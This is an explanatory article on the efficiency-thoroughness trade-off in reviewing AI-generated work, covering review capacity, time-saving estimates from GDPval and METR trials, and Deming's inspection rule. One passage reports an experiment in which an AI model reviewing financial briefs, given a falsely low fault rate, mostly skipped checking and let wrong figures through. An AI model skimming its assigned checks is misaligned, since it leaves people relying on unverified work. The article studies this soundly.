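# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in reviewing AI-generated work

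## What is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off?

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle is a claim from safety research that people and organisations divide limited time and effort between doing a piece of work and preparing and checking it, so more of one leaves less of the other. Erik Hollnagel's 2009 book *The ETTO Principle* described this trade-off as a normal part of work, in which people usually give up thoroughness. The principle is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems now draft programs, court filings, reports and translations in minutes, while a person who means to rely on a draft still has to read it.

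The idea is older than the book. Vinson (2006), in *Failures and ETTO*, quoted an overview in which Hollnagel, then at the University of Linköping, argued that the flexibility of human work is the reason for both its efficiency and its failures, though never the cause of the failures. In the book, Hollnagel likewise argues that good and bad outcomes come from the same processes, and that a separate theory of "human error" is unnecessary.

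Hollnagel (2013) gives the clearest short definition in *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides with the same title as his book. He wrote that people and organisations "practically always" trade the resources they use to prepare an activity against the resources they use to do it. They favour efficiency when output comes first, and thoroughness when safety and quality do. It follows, he argued, that nobody can maximise both at once, and that no activity can be expected to succeed without a minimum of each.

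Hounsgaard (2018), a Danish health-care quality adviser who works with Hollnagel, defines thoroughness and efficiency in the talk *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*. People are thorough when they go ahead only once they are confident that the conditions for success exist and that the activity will have no unwanted results. They are efficient when they use just enough resources to reach a result "good enough to be accepted". Time, money, staff, fatigue and mental effort all count as resources. The producer's idea of "enough" therefore depends on who accepts the work, so a reviewer who looks less closely probably also changes the work that people send her.

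Even a careful person can't maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, because thinking and doing compete for the same time. According to Hollnagel, someone who spends too long recognising the situation and planning will neglect pending actions and miss new events, while someone who spends too little will overlook preconditions and see what they expected to see. People also seldom know in advance how much time they will have, because interruptions come without warning, so it makes sense to save time wherever that looks harmless and keep it for the next surprise. In Hollnagel's air traffic control example, a controller who shortens the standard wording of an approach clearance saves about 1.7 seconds. With some 14 transmissions per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving even one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of every hour.

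### The vocabulary of review

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers return part of an order. A programmer describes the feature to an AI coding system, which writes four hundred lines of code. She submits them as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody has to approve before it joins the shared program. A colleague then reviews the code. Review means that a person examines the finished work before anyone uses it, so the shop's automated checks, tests that run by themselves on every pull request, are useful but don't count as review. The colleague notices that the code refunds the delivery fee twice if a customer sends two items back separately, so he returns the request. Correcting the fault is rework, and it takes his time as well as hers because he has to look at the new version. He does not notice that the code ignores discount vouchers, and the shop starts refunding more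 than some customers paid. This is an escaped error, a fault that passes review and reaches use.

The amount of checking the shop does depends on review coverage and review depth. Review coverage is the share of outputs that a person examines at all, and review depth is how closely that person checks them. The colleague could have worked through the refund of ten awkward orders by hand, or he could have scrolled to the bottom and pressed the button without writing a word, which is a silent approval. The shop's records would show one reviewed pull request either way, so depth is harder to measure than coverage. Review capacity is the amount of output that the available qualified people can examine at a given depth. If the shop's reviewers have five hours a day between them and a proper review takes half an hour, they can review ten pull requests a day.

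### The rules for saving effort

Hollnagel collected phrases people use to justify saving effort, and he calls them ETTO rules. Hounsgaard lists seventeen that concern work. None is about AI, but all apply easily to reviewing AI-generated work.

| Rule | In the review of AI output |
|---|---|
| "It looks fine" | The legal brief is fluent and well laid out, so the reader does not open the cited cases. |
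| "It is not really important" | The change only affects an internal report. |
| "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | The last forty summaries held up, and the forty-first goes out unread. |
| "It is good enough for now" | The reviewer approves clumsy code and leaves a note to tidy it. |
| "It will be checked later by someone else" | A junior lawyer passes the draft on, since a partner has to sign it. |
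| "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | The automated checks passed, and surely the colleague who requested the code has read it. |
| "Doing it this way is much quicker" | The reviewer reads the AI system's summary of the change in place of the change. |
| "There is no time (or resources) to do it now" | She approves on Friday and means to try the program on Monday. |
| "We must not use too much of X" | Specialists are expensive, so a generalist checks the medical translation. |
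| "I cannot remember how to do it" | Running the program takes a set-up he has forgotten, so he only reads it. |
| "We always do it in this way here" | The team spot-checks first pages, a habit from the days when people wrote the reports. |
| "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | The reference has an author, a journal and a page number, as real references do. |
| "It normally works" | Database queries of this kind have never caused trouble. |
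| "We must get this done" | Thirty requests are waiting and the manager has asked about them twice. |
| "It must be ready in time" | The court closes its filing system at midnight. |
| "If you don't say anything, I won't either" | The author does not mention that an AI system wrote the section, and the reviewer does not ask. |
| "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" | The reviewer defers to the programmer on tax law, and the programmer had deferred to the AI system. |

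Most of these are sensible most of the time, which is the difficulty with them. "It normally works" is an inference from experience, sometimes long experience. Hollnagel retells a case from 1931 of a circular-saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers, against instructions, although he had a push stick. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, over fifteen hundred times in all, before he lost his thumb. A reviewer who has approved a few hundred AI-written changes with little checking is in a similar position, and she also may not hear about the errors she missed.

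"It has been checked earlier by someone else" can mislead even when the earlier check was careful. *ETTO's* (2009), Patient Safety Solutions' review of the book, retells its story of a sightseeing aircraft with unreliable fuel gauges, whose crew always measured the fuel in the tanks by hand before a flight. One day the auxiliary tanks held the fuel for the trip and the main tanks held only the reserve, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The briefing mentioned this without stressing it. The pilot asked whether someone had measured the fuel in the main tanks and was truthfully told yes, but did not learn from this how much fuel they held. The engines failed soon after take-off, and the crew made an emergency landing. A reviewer of AI-written code can easily make the same mistake with automated checks, by taking a pass to mean that the program does what we need when it shows only that the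 program does what the tests require.

Hollnagel's slides list several organisational counterparts to these phrases. One is negative reporting, where staff report only what has gone wrong, so silence is taken to mean that all is well. In review, a manager who sees an approval without comment can't tell whether the reviewer read the work carefully and found nothing wrong. Another is the reduction of redundancy, as when an organisation that has two people read every translation cuts the second reader, who seemed to add nothing because the first usually caught the faults. Production targets and cuts to "unnecessary" costs limit the reviewer's hours more directly. Perhaps the most familiar is the double-bind, as when official policy requires staff to verify everything an AI system produces but the schedule allows four minutes a document.

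### Thoroughness at the handovers

Hollnagel recommends that people reverse their usual preference at selected points and deliberately put thoroughness before efficiency. He calls this TETO, a thoroughness-efficiency trade-off, and wants it where work passes from one part of a system to another, if that passage is critical to both output and safety. If all staff followed every procedure to the letter, output would collapse without any certain gain in safety. Trade unions have used this tactic, known as work-to-rule, as a form of industrial action. Letting everyone put speed first would endanger the system, possibly quite soon.

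Part of the reason is that, as Hollnagel puts it, efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present. People at later stages can work fast only if they can rely on the work they receive, and for that someone has to have been thorough earlier.

Shortcuts on the two sides of a handover can also fit together badly without anyone noticing. Hounsgaard describes an example from a Danish referral pathway for patients with suspected cancer. The general practitioner was supposed to read the full text of the CT scan report, but he read only the headings, which saved time for other patients and had always worked. He expected the heading to cover every finding that needed action. Hospital staff followed the agreed procedure, which was to put only the main finding on the suspected cancer there and leave out incidental findings. Physicians at the Spine Centre, the next stage, were supposed to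 assess the scan before admission. They normally looked only at the referral and the patient's age, because they had a target of assessing all referrals the same day and both the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked.

Each of these shortcuts is defensible on its own, but together they could let an incidental finding that needs treatment pass through three groups of professionals without anyone acting on it. A full reading at one of the handoffs between groups would have helped. More diligence at the hospital would not have helped much, because the hospital was doing nothing wrong by its own standard.

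Putting AI output into use is a crossing of this kind. The programmer skims the code because a colleague will review it, the colleague skims it because the programmer has presumably read it, and whoever releases the program assumes that both have reviewed it. Under TETO, the firm would pick a point, such as where a change affects payments or where a filing leaves the office, and require a review there that doesn't rely on the earlier ones.

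### When the producer is a machine

In the book, Hollnagel remarks that the trade-off is a characteristic of people, and therefore of organisations. He says a machine makes it only if its designers have built it in, and then by algorithm, where a person would use a rule of thumb. He was writing well before today's language models, and the contrast fits them imperfectly, because the number of sources such a system consults before answering comes out of training and not from a rule someone wrote. I think a weaker version of his point still holds. Developers and users determine how much checking the system does before it delivers its work, through training, settings and instructions, and the system does not become more careful because a mistake would be embarrassing in a particular case.

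A person who writes a report looks things up as she works and remembers afterwards which paragraph she was unsure of. When an AI system writes it, nobody has that knowledge when the review begins. The person who requested the draft saves time, but much of the thoroughness that used to be part of writing becomes a task for the reviewer. The slow pace of human writing also used to limit how much arrived for review in a day, and that limit is now much looser. The reviewer is the only party who still adjusts care to circumstances in Hollnagel's sense, and she does so under all the pressures in the table above.

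His remark is also hopeful, because if designers set a machine's trade-off, they can also set a minimum level of thoroughness. An automated check that runs on every pull request will run even on the Friday before a deadline, when a person would be least careful.

### Can the principle be wrong?

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off deserves suspicion because it can be made to fit any outcome. If a reviewer misses a fault, she favoured efficiency. If she finds it and the release slips, she favoured thoroughness, and if all goes well, she struck a good balance. Hollnagel is open to this criticism because he holds that making the trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that people are expected to have been thorough once hindsight shows that efficiency was a mistake (the "ETTO fallacy").

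Patient Safety Solutions, though sympathetic to the principle, called it "a great concept looking for a useful application". It found the principle helpful for understanding events that had already happened, and hoped that its main use would be in designing new processes. Hounsgaard writes that, over six years, the rules helped her predict how the results of human tasks would vary when she designed a workflow. She is describing her own experience as a practitioner, and does not report how many predictions failed.

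Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) make a wider charge in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*. They apply the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that a line of research makes progress only if its successive theories predict something new and some of those predictions come true. They argue that most safety theories fail this test because industry adopts them before anyone has tested them, and researchers then elaborate them without adding confirmed predictions. Their examples include resilience engineering and Safety-II, two schools of thought closely tied to Hollnagel. Safety-II is his later proposal to study what goes right as well as what goes wrong. Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, adds that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that such approaches affect occupational safety. But his criticism is about whether acting on these ideas prevents accidents. Even if it doesn't,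 people could still trade care for speed exactly as Hollnagel describes.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sharply criticises Safety-II, but her criticism applies only partly here. Her *Safety III* (2020) draws on Hollnagel's two books on Safety-II, not on the ETTO book. She disputes his statement that safety, as traditionally practised, competes with productivity. She argues that preventing accidents usually raises productivity, because accidents are so disruptive and because operators who need not fear causing a tragedy can focus more on efficiency. This is a good argument against the view that care always reduces output in the long run. It is a weaker objection to the ETTO principle, which concerns how people use the time they have now, and TETO already assumes that taking care now makes work faster later.

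Her objection to vague terms applies more directly to the trade-off. Hollnagel claims that things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome. Leveson (2026) argues in *Safety-III* that this is either empty or false, because a driver who brakes in time has done something different from a driver who does not. The ETTO book makes much the same claim about success and failure. A defender can answer that the habit is what stays the same. The general practitioner who reads only headings does so on days when nothing goes wrong as well as on the day something does, and an observer could confirm that beforehand. The claim therefore has content only where someone has described the habit independently of the accident.

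The two largely agree about the behaviour itself. Leveson warns that when people skip a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they learn that skipping it is safe, as the saw operator did. She also describes outpatient surgery, where physicians and nurses often waive safety contros that slow the work and add cost. This is an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, though she doesn't call it one. But she rejects leaving people to manage the trade-off when better design could remove or reduce the conflict.

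For the review of AI output, the principle can take a form that might turn out false: when output rises faster than review capacity, either queues lengthen or coverage or depth falls. Let *N* be the number of outputs that people submit each day, *c* the coverage they aim for, *H* the reviewers' hours per day and *t* the hours that one examination takes at the chosen depth. Capacity is then *H*/*t*, and whenever *cN* is larger than that, the queue grows each day by

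*cN* − *H*/*t*.

The online shop's reviewers had five hours a day and needed half an hour per request, so they could handle ten requests a day. Say the coding system raises submissions from ten a day to twenty. If the reviewers keep examining everything as closely as before, the queue grows by ten requests a day and reaches fifty after a working week. They can avoid the queue by examining only half of the requests, or by spending fifteen minutes on each one.

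Put this way, the prediction risks being true by arithmetic alone. To make it testable, an investigator has to measure capacity before output rises and measure depth by something other than minutes, such as the share of known faults planted in pull requests that reviewers find. If output then doubles while staff and tools stay the same, and waiting times, coverage and the share of planted faults found all hold steady, the prediction has failed. The likely explanation is that the reviewers had uncounted slack or that their slower reading had been adding nothing. Better tools or extra reviewers can raise capacity, but the investigator has to measure that rise separately. Otherwise, a defender of the prediction could explain away any contrary result by saying that capacity must have grown.

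Hollnagel's view that people usually sacrifice thoroughness supports the bolder prediction that reviewers under pressure for output should check less of the work, and check it less closely, before their queues grow much. This should be especially true where managers can see the queue but cannot tell when a page was skimmed. A team whose queue grew for months while its reviewers kept finding the same share of planted faults would be evidence against the prediction. It is easiest to look for this pattern in software, because code-review systems record when each pull request arrived, who approved it and whether they wrote anything.

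## Does AI still save time once review is counted?

AI often still saves time after someone has reviewed its output, but the saving is much smaller than the speed of generation suggests, and in some settings it disappears. The comparison has to include all the human time on both sides. For a given piece of work, AI saves time only if

prompting + review + (fault rate × rework) < human authoring + the review that human work already received.

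Prompting is the time a person spends explaining the task to the AI. The fault rate is the share of outputs with a fault that needs correcting, and rework is the average time one correction takes. The right-hand side includes review because many organisations already had a second person read human work, so those hours are not extra time added by using AI.

Reviewing an AI output takes time even if the output is correct, whereas rework is needed only if it is faulty. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an economic model of firms that use AI, takes as a basic assumption that workers must set aside review capacity for every output, because identifying the correct ones takes effort. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which concerns AI in scientific research, likewise notes that reading the original sources or reproducing a result takes time even when the AI's contribution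 proves sound. Review time depends on the novelty of the contribution, the available evidence, the reviewer's expertise and the stakes. Length is a poor guide, since a two-line legal conclusion can take longer to check than ten pages of routine text.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a report and a colleague needs half an hour to review it, for a total of 4.5 hours. With AI, the analyst spends half an hour on prompting, but 30% of the resulting reports are faulty, and each fix takes three hours. A full review takes 2.5 hours and finds every fault, while a skim takes half an hour and finds a third of them. For simplicity, the human-written version has no faults, which biases the comparison in its favor.

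| | Writing or prompting | Review | Rework | Total | Escaped errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4 h | 0.5 h | 0 h | 4.5 h | 0 |
| AI with full review | 0.5 h | 2.5 h | 0.9 h | 3.9 h | 0 |
| AI with a skim | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 0.3 h | 1.3 h | 0.2 |

AI saves 13% of the time with a full review and 71% with a skim, a difference of 2.6 hours. Two of those hours come from reading less, and the other 0.6 come from less rework, because faults that the skim misses don't get fixed. A team that switches to skimming and tracks only its own hours would see both review time and rework fall, and might conclude that the AI system had become more reliable.

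The skim also lets through 0.2 errors per report, or one in every five reports. Since it saves 2.6 hours per report, it is worthwhile only if an escaped error takes less than 2.6 / 0.2 = 13 hours to fix. Above 13 hours, the full review takes less time overall, and above 16 hours, the skimmed AI report takes more time than one written by hand. A wrong figure on an internal slide might take ten minutes to correct. An invented precedent in a court filing could easily take more than 13 hours, much of it spent by people who saved no time from the skim.

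*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes that every claim about time saved should come with a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the additional escaped errors per task. The preprint is by an independent researcher who prepared it with substantial help from AI. Published studies rarely report enough to calculate this figure, but a field experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues does. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes for 0.245 additional wrong answers per task, so AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The figure doesn't carry over to ordinary consulting work, because the task was chosen as one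 that GPT-4 handled badly.

Lijo also directly compared checking with skimming, but used an AI model in place of a human reviewer. The model checked short financial briefs against company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure. Its instructions counted three minutes for each filing line it looked up and ten hours for each error it missed. When the instructions gave the true fault rate, the model missed no wrong figures. When they gave a rate of 3%, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times in the instructions, this saved an average of 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The experiment was small, used one model and invented times, and didn't test human reviewers, but it shows how a false belief about reliability can produce apparent savings that come entirely from less checking.

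### The ceiling on gains

Even if the AI system produced free, instant and faultless reports without any prompting from the analyst, a 2.5-hour review of every report would limit the firm to working 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8 times as fast as before. With half an hour of prompting, the limit would be 1.5 times.

This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work in general, and Lijo derives the same kind of limit from the time people spend specifying, waiting and checking.

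In the example, shortening the review saves much more time than improving the AI system. Halving the review time cuts the total from 3.9 hours to 2.65, while halving the fault rate from 30% to 15% cuts it only to 3.45. Better tools might halve the review time without loss of quality, but a manager can also shorten the review by asking for less care, which has no immediate downside. The fault rate also matters, because at 50% a full review leaves no saving.

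A similar limit applies to a whole production process. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog overview last updated in October 2026, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25–35% of software development. If that part took no time and everything else stayed the same, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

The ceiling on time savings applies only while the firm reviews everything at the same depth. A long enough record of faultless work might justify reviewing a system's output less, depending on how much checking is worth the time it takes.

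### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published version of this accounting. It tested AI models on realistic office tasks designed by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The speed comparison uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the models' work with an expert's version without knowing which was which.

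Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models complete these tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures include only the model's running time and usage fees. The paper itself also counts human time. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, according to self-reports checked by other professionals, while reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert, so its drafts took about 4.5 minutes. Experts preferred its version 39% of the time.

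Patwardhan and colleagues then imagined an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time,

or about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The gain falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. If the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, it rises to 1.39. For the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the single try gave 0.87, so using the model and reviewing its work took longer than doing the task alone. With repeated tries the figure was 0.46, because each failed attempt cost another review.

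These estimates probably understate how much time AI saves. They count every output that lost to the expert's version as useless, but when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs again, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share of the losing outputs, or about 18% of all outputs, the same formula would give a gain of roughly 2.2. The comparison also leaves out the time spent reviewing human work, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Adding 109 minutes of review to every human version, including those that replace failed AI drafts, raises the single-try gain to about 1.2.

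Other omissions favour AI. The formula leaves out the time spent on prompting because the tasks came with complete written instructions, which someone has to write in ordinary work. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad output. Finally, it ignores the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs.

Lijo calculates a range for the gain rather than assuming a repair time. If repairs take no time, the gain is 3.56; if each failure means starting again, it is 1.12. Even instant generation would raise the upper figure only to about 3.7, because the 109-minute review remains. The models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably win more often, which moves the result towards the top of the range but not past it. The 109-minute figure is less reliable because it comes from graders who were comparing documents for a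 study. A professional who had to sign the work might take longer, or might know the client and need much less time.

### METR's randomised trial

The best-known experiment on real work found that AI saved no time. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source programs, which they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

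Some of the time went into checking. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI system's suggestions, and often read, tested and edited code before discarding it. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all said they had to modify it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

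The 9% of time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output is too small to explain the slowdown alone. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that work would account for about 11 minutes, while the slowdown is 19 minutes even after subtracting any time saved on writing code. The 9% may leave out some checking, since the recordings had a separate category for testing and debugging. But Becker and colleagues identify other likely causes. The developers knew their programs very well, the programs were large and complicated, and the AI systems lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The developers may also have used AI where it didn't help because they were optimistic about it.

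The trial's 19% figure covers only the time of the developer who did the task, not the time of the other developer who typically reviewed the finished pull request. It does include the first developer's corrections after this review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. That difference could easily be chance.

Lijo reanalysed the trial's public data and found that the headline result depends on the choice of average. By one average, AI made tasks 19% slower; by another, it added 24% to total hours. With only 16 developers, a more cautious statistical method gives an interval for the 19% that just includes zero. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. So the trial is decent evidence that these developers weren't saving the time they believed they were, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the slowdown.

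The first trial is also out of date as a measure of today's tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimates.

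People who use these tools report far larger gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median gain of three times in their speed and 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they remembered the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in the first trial.

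### Newer measurements of checking time

Direct measurements of review time per output remain scarce. The 2026 studies that come closest disagree, partly because the reviewers were doing different jobs.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) gave three physicians AI drafts of reports on how well patients with chronic illnesses were following their treatment. Across 24 cases, the physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own usual writing and changed only about 8% of the content, but they reported that the drafts didn't save significant time. They were still responsible for each report, so they had to verify all of it. In terms of the inequality, there was little rework, but review took up the time that the drafts freed. The study is tiny and relies on the physicians' impressions, but it shows that accurate drafts don't necessarily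 save time.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports the opposite result for an AI system that drafts reports on CT scans. Readers could copy and edit the drafts, and the average time they reported for interpreting a scan and preparing the report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. A likely reason for the difference is that radiologists have to examine the scan anyway. This is the main work when they write the report themselves, and it also lets them check an AI draft, so the draft saves writing time without adding a separate review task. The times alone can't rule out that readers looked less carefully once they had a plausible draft.

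Long documents can take a lot of human time after the AI system has finished. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) logged a total of 46 hours and 33 minutes for 13 authors who produced a climate report with an AI assistant over 104 versions. They spent 73% of that time on the phase in which the AI-drafted sections doubled in length and the references grew from 26 to 79. The log is approximate because it includes some idle minutes and misses proofreading done elsewhere. The total is far more than the few minutes that generation takes, but it can't by itself show that using AI saved time.

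*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 people on how they divide their time when they review a pull request that is a serious candidate for merging. They ranked eight activities, first for human-written code and then for AI-written code. Running the code or trying it out moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written code to 4.91 for AI-written code, while writing feedback moved down. The ranks don't measure minutes spent, but they suggest that reviewers rely less on reading alone when an AI system wrote the code. Running a program can take much longer than reading a change to it.

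### Gains that do not need less review

Several experiments found that people with AI worked faster and did no worse. Lijo lists a writing experiment in which participants took 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. Lijo also lists another part of the consulting experiment, on tasks that suited GPT-4, in which consultants were 25% faster and graders scored their work about a third higher. The graders judged overall quality and did not search for missed errors, so the results don't settle how much hidden repair work remained. But they make it unlikely that AI saves time only through skipped checks or lower standards.

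The claim fails most clearly where people can verify an output quickly. If a complete review of the analyst's report took 15 minutes instead of 2.5 hours, the AI version would take 1.65 hours, a saving of 63% with no escaped errors. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first commercial uses of AI to catch on because a person can judge them in seconds. They expect quick verification to become less typical as AI systems take on longer and riskier tasks, and they expect competition to then push firms to use unverified work. Their argument is theoretical, but the early pattern they describe is easy to recognise.

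Design can make work quicker to verify. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers into tables. Its users wanted to check the results before accepting them, some by comparing each value with the supporting paragraph and others by going to the original paper. They still preferred checking filled-in fields to filling an empty table, and one estimated that a job of two to three months now took one month. That is a single user's guess, but a saving is plausible because confirming a number in a known passage is much easier than finding the passage.

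Tasks with reliable automated tests are another exception. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the programmers could see the automated tests their server had to pass. The task was complete once the server passed them, so the code needed little further review. In real software, the time saved depends on how much of the required behaviour the tests cover.

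*The Novelty Bottleneck* sorts tasks by how new they are and how far software can check the result, which gives four cases with different demands on human time.

| | Software can check the result | A person has to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | Simple bug fixes: human time stays roughly constant as tasks get larger | Standard reports: review grows with the size of the task |
| New kind of task | A new algorithm with tests: people still specify what they want, but the AI system corrects many of its own mistakes | Research or product strategy: people must both specify and review, and both grow with the task |

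Automated checks remove much of the review, but a person still has to specify what the right answer should be for anything new, because it's possible to know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

AI adds no review time when the human version would need an equally long review. If every report in the worked example had always received a 2.5-hour review, the human version would take 6.5 hours, and using AI with the same review would save 40% of the time instead of 13%. The ceiling on the speedup would rise from 1.8 to 2.6. This is probably true of much safety-critical work, where a second person checks everything regardless of who or what wrote it.

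Open-source projects may be reviewing more of the code AI agents submit, though not necessarily more closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked pull requests by AI agents and by people, and found that the share of agents' requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026. The human share was about 14%. Agents' requests were still merged faster than human ones in every month of the study, although their median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. They could have been merged faster because the changes were simpler or because reviewers looked at them less closely, and merge times can't distinguish the two.

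## How much checking is worth its cost?

Checking less makes sense when the time saved outweighs the harm done by the errors missed. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality, gave a rule for deciding when this is the case in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. His typical case was a factory deciding whether to inspect the parts it buys, but he also applied the rule to paperwork in banks, department stores and payroll offices.

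Let *p* be the fault rate, *k*₁ the cost of checking one item and *k*₂ the cost of an escaped error. Checking costs *k*₁ per item, while not checking costs *p* × *k*₂ per item on average. The firm should therefore check everything if

*p* > *k*₁ / *k*₂

and nothing if *p* is lower. Strictly, *k*₂ is only the extra cost of finding a fault late, because the firm has to replace the faulty item in either case. Checking some of the items is never the cheapest policy, since the items are alike and a reason to check one of them is a reason to check them all.

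Deming describes a television manufacturer that spent 30 cents testing each circuit it bought. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost about $30, so testing every circuit was worthwhile only if the fault rate was above 0.30 / 30 = 1%. Only one or two in 10,000 were faulty, so the tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit. Across all the circuits in a set, the waste came to nearly a tenth of the cost of making it. Deming contrasts this with an office where checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The threshold there was one mistake in 2,000 transactions, and staff made at least one in 1,000, so the office had good reason to check every transaction.

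Suppose that reviewing a piece of AI-generated work takes one hour and an error that escapes review takes 50 hours to repair. Full review then saves time only if the fault rate is above 1/50, or 2%. If a new model lowers the rate from 5% to 1%, the policy that takes the least time changes from full review to none. At the new rate, a team that handles 1,000 items a year would spend 1,000 hours on review to avoid about 500 hours of repairs, so it could save about 500 hours a year by stopping.

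### Rare errors that cost a fortune

This calculation assumes that every escaped error wastes the same number of hours. Suppose instead that one in 200 wastes 20,000 hours, about ten years of one person's work, perhaps because it exposes customers' private data, while the other 199 still waste 50 hours each. The average is then (199 × 50 + 20,000) / 200, or about 150 hours, and the threshold falls to 0.67%. A fault rate of 1% is above that, so full review is worthwhile again.

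| Fault rate | Average cost of an escaped error | Cost per item without review | Cost per item with review | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 h | 2.5 h | 1 h | Review everything |
| 1% | 50 h | 0.5 h | 1 h | Review nothing |
| 1% | 150 h | 1.5 h | 1 h | Review everything |

The team can't easily learn from experience whether it is in the second row or the third. At a 1% fault rate, the very damaging error turns up about once in 20,000 items, or once every 20 years for this team. If the team stops reviewing and handles 2,000 items, it has a 90% chance of not meeting one. Its managers will then see only about 20 escaped errors that each lost 50 hours, and will reasonably conclude that review was a waste of time, much as Hollnagel's saw operator was reassured by more than 1,500 such experiences.

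The result also depends on guesses that nobody can check. If the expensive error makes up one in 400 escaped errors instead of one in 200, the average falls to about 100 hours, and the total hours are the same whether everything is reviewed or nothing is. Ten errors a year are too few to tell the two rates apart. Deming acknowledged a similar problem with faults that reach customers. He wrote that repairs are only a small part of their cost, and that the business lost from unhappy customers and the people they talk to may be enormous but is impossible to estimate.

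It may be easier to start from the loss at which review breaks even, which is 100 hours per escaped error at a fault rate of 1%. A manager who can't estimate the loss from a data leak may still be able to say whether 100 hours is too low. This still assumes that the firm cares only about averages. A company with ten employees might not survive a loss of 20,000 hours, so it could sensibly do more review than the rule recommends.

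### Knowing the fault rate

A firm usually learns the fault rate of AI-generated work by reviewing it, so a firm that stops reviewing also stops learning whether that decision is still justified. Deming warned that people who lack information should not adopt a policy of no inspection. A firm needs evidence from past performance that the fault rate will stay below the threshold, and even then it should keep checking some of the work. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a short guide to the rule, likewise tells buyers to keep inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

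A team needs about 150 consecutive reviews without a fault to be 95% confident that a model's fault rate is below 2%, and about 450 to be equally confident that it is below 0.67%. Even a model with a true fault rate of 1% has only about a one-in-five chance of producing 150 faultless items in a row.

The measured rate also includes only the faults that reviewers notice. Deming thought that people who check paperwork find half of the errors, or two thirds at best. If reviewers of AI output find only half, a measured fault rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%, which is the threshold in the simple example.

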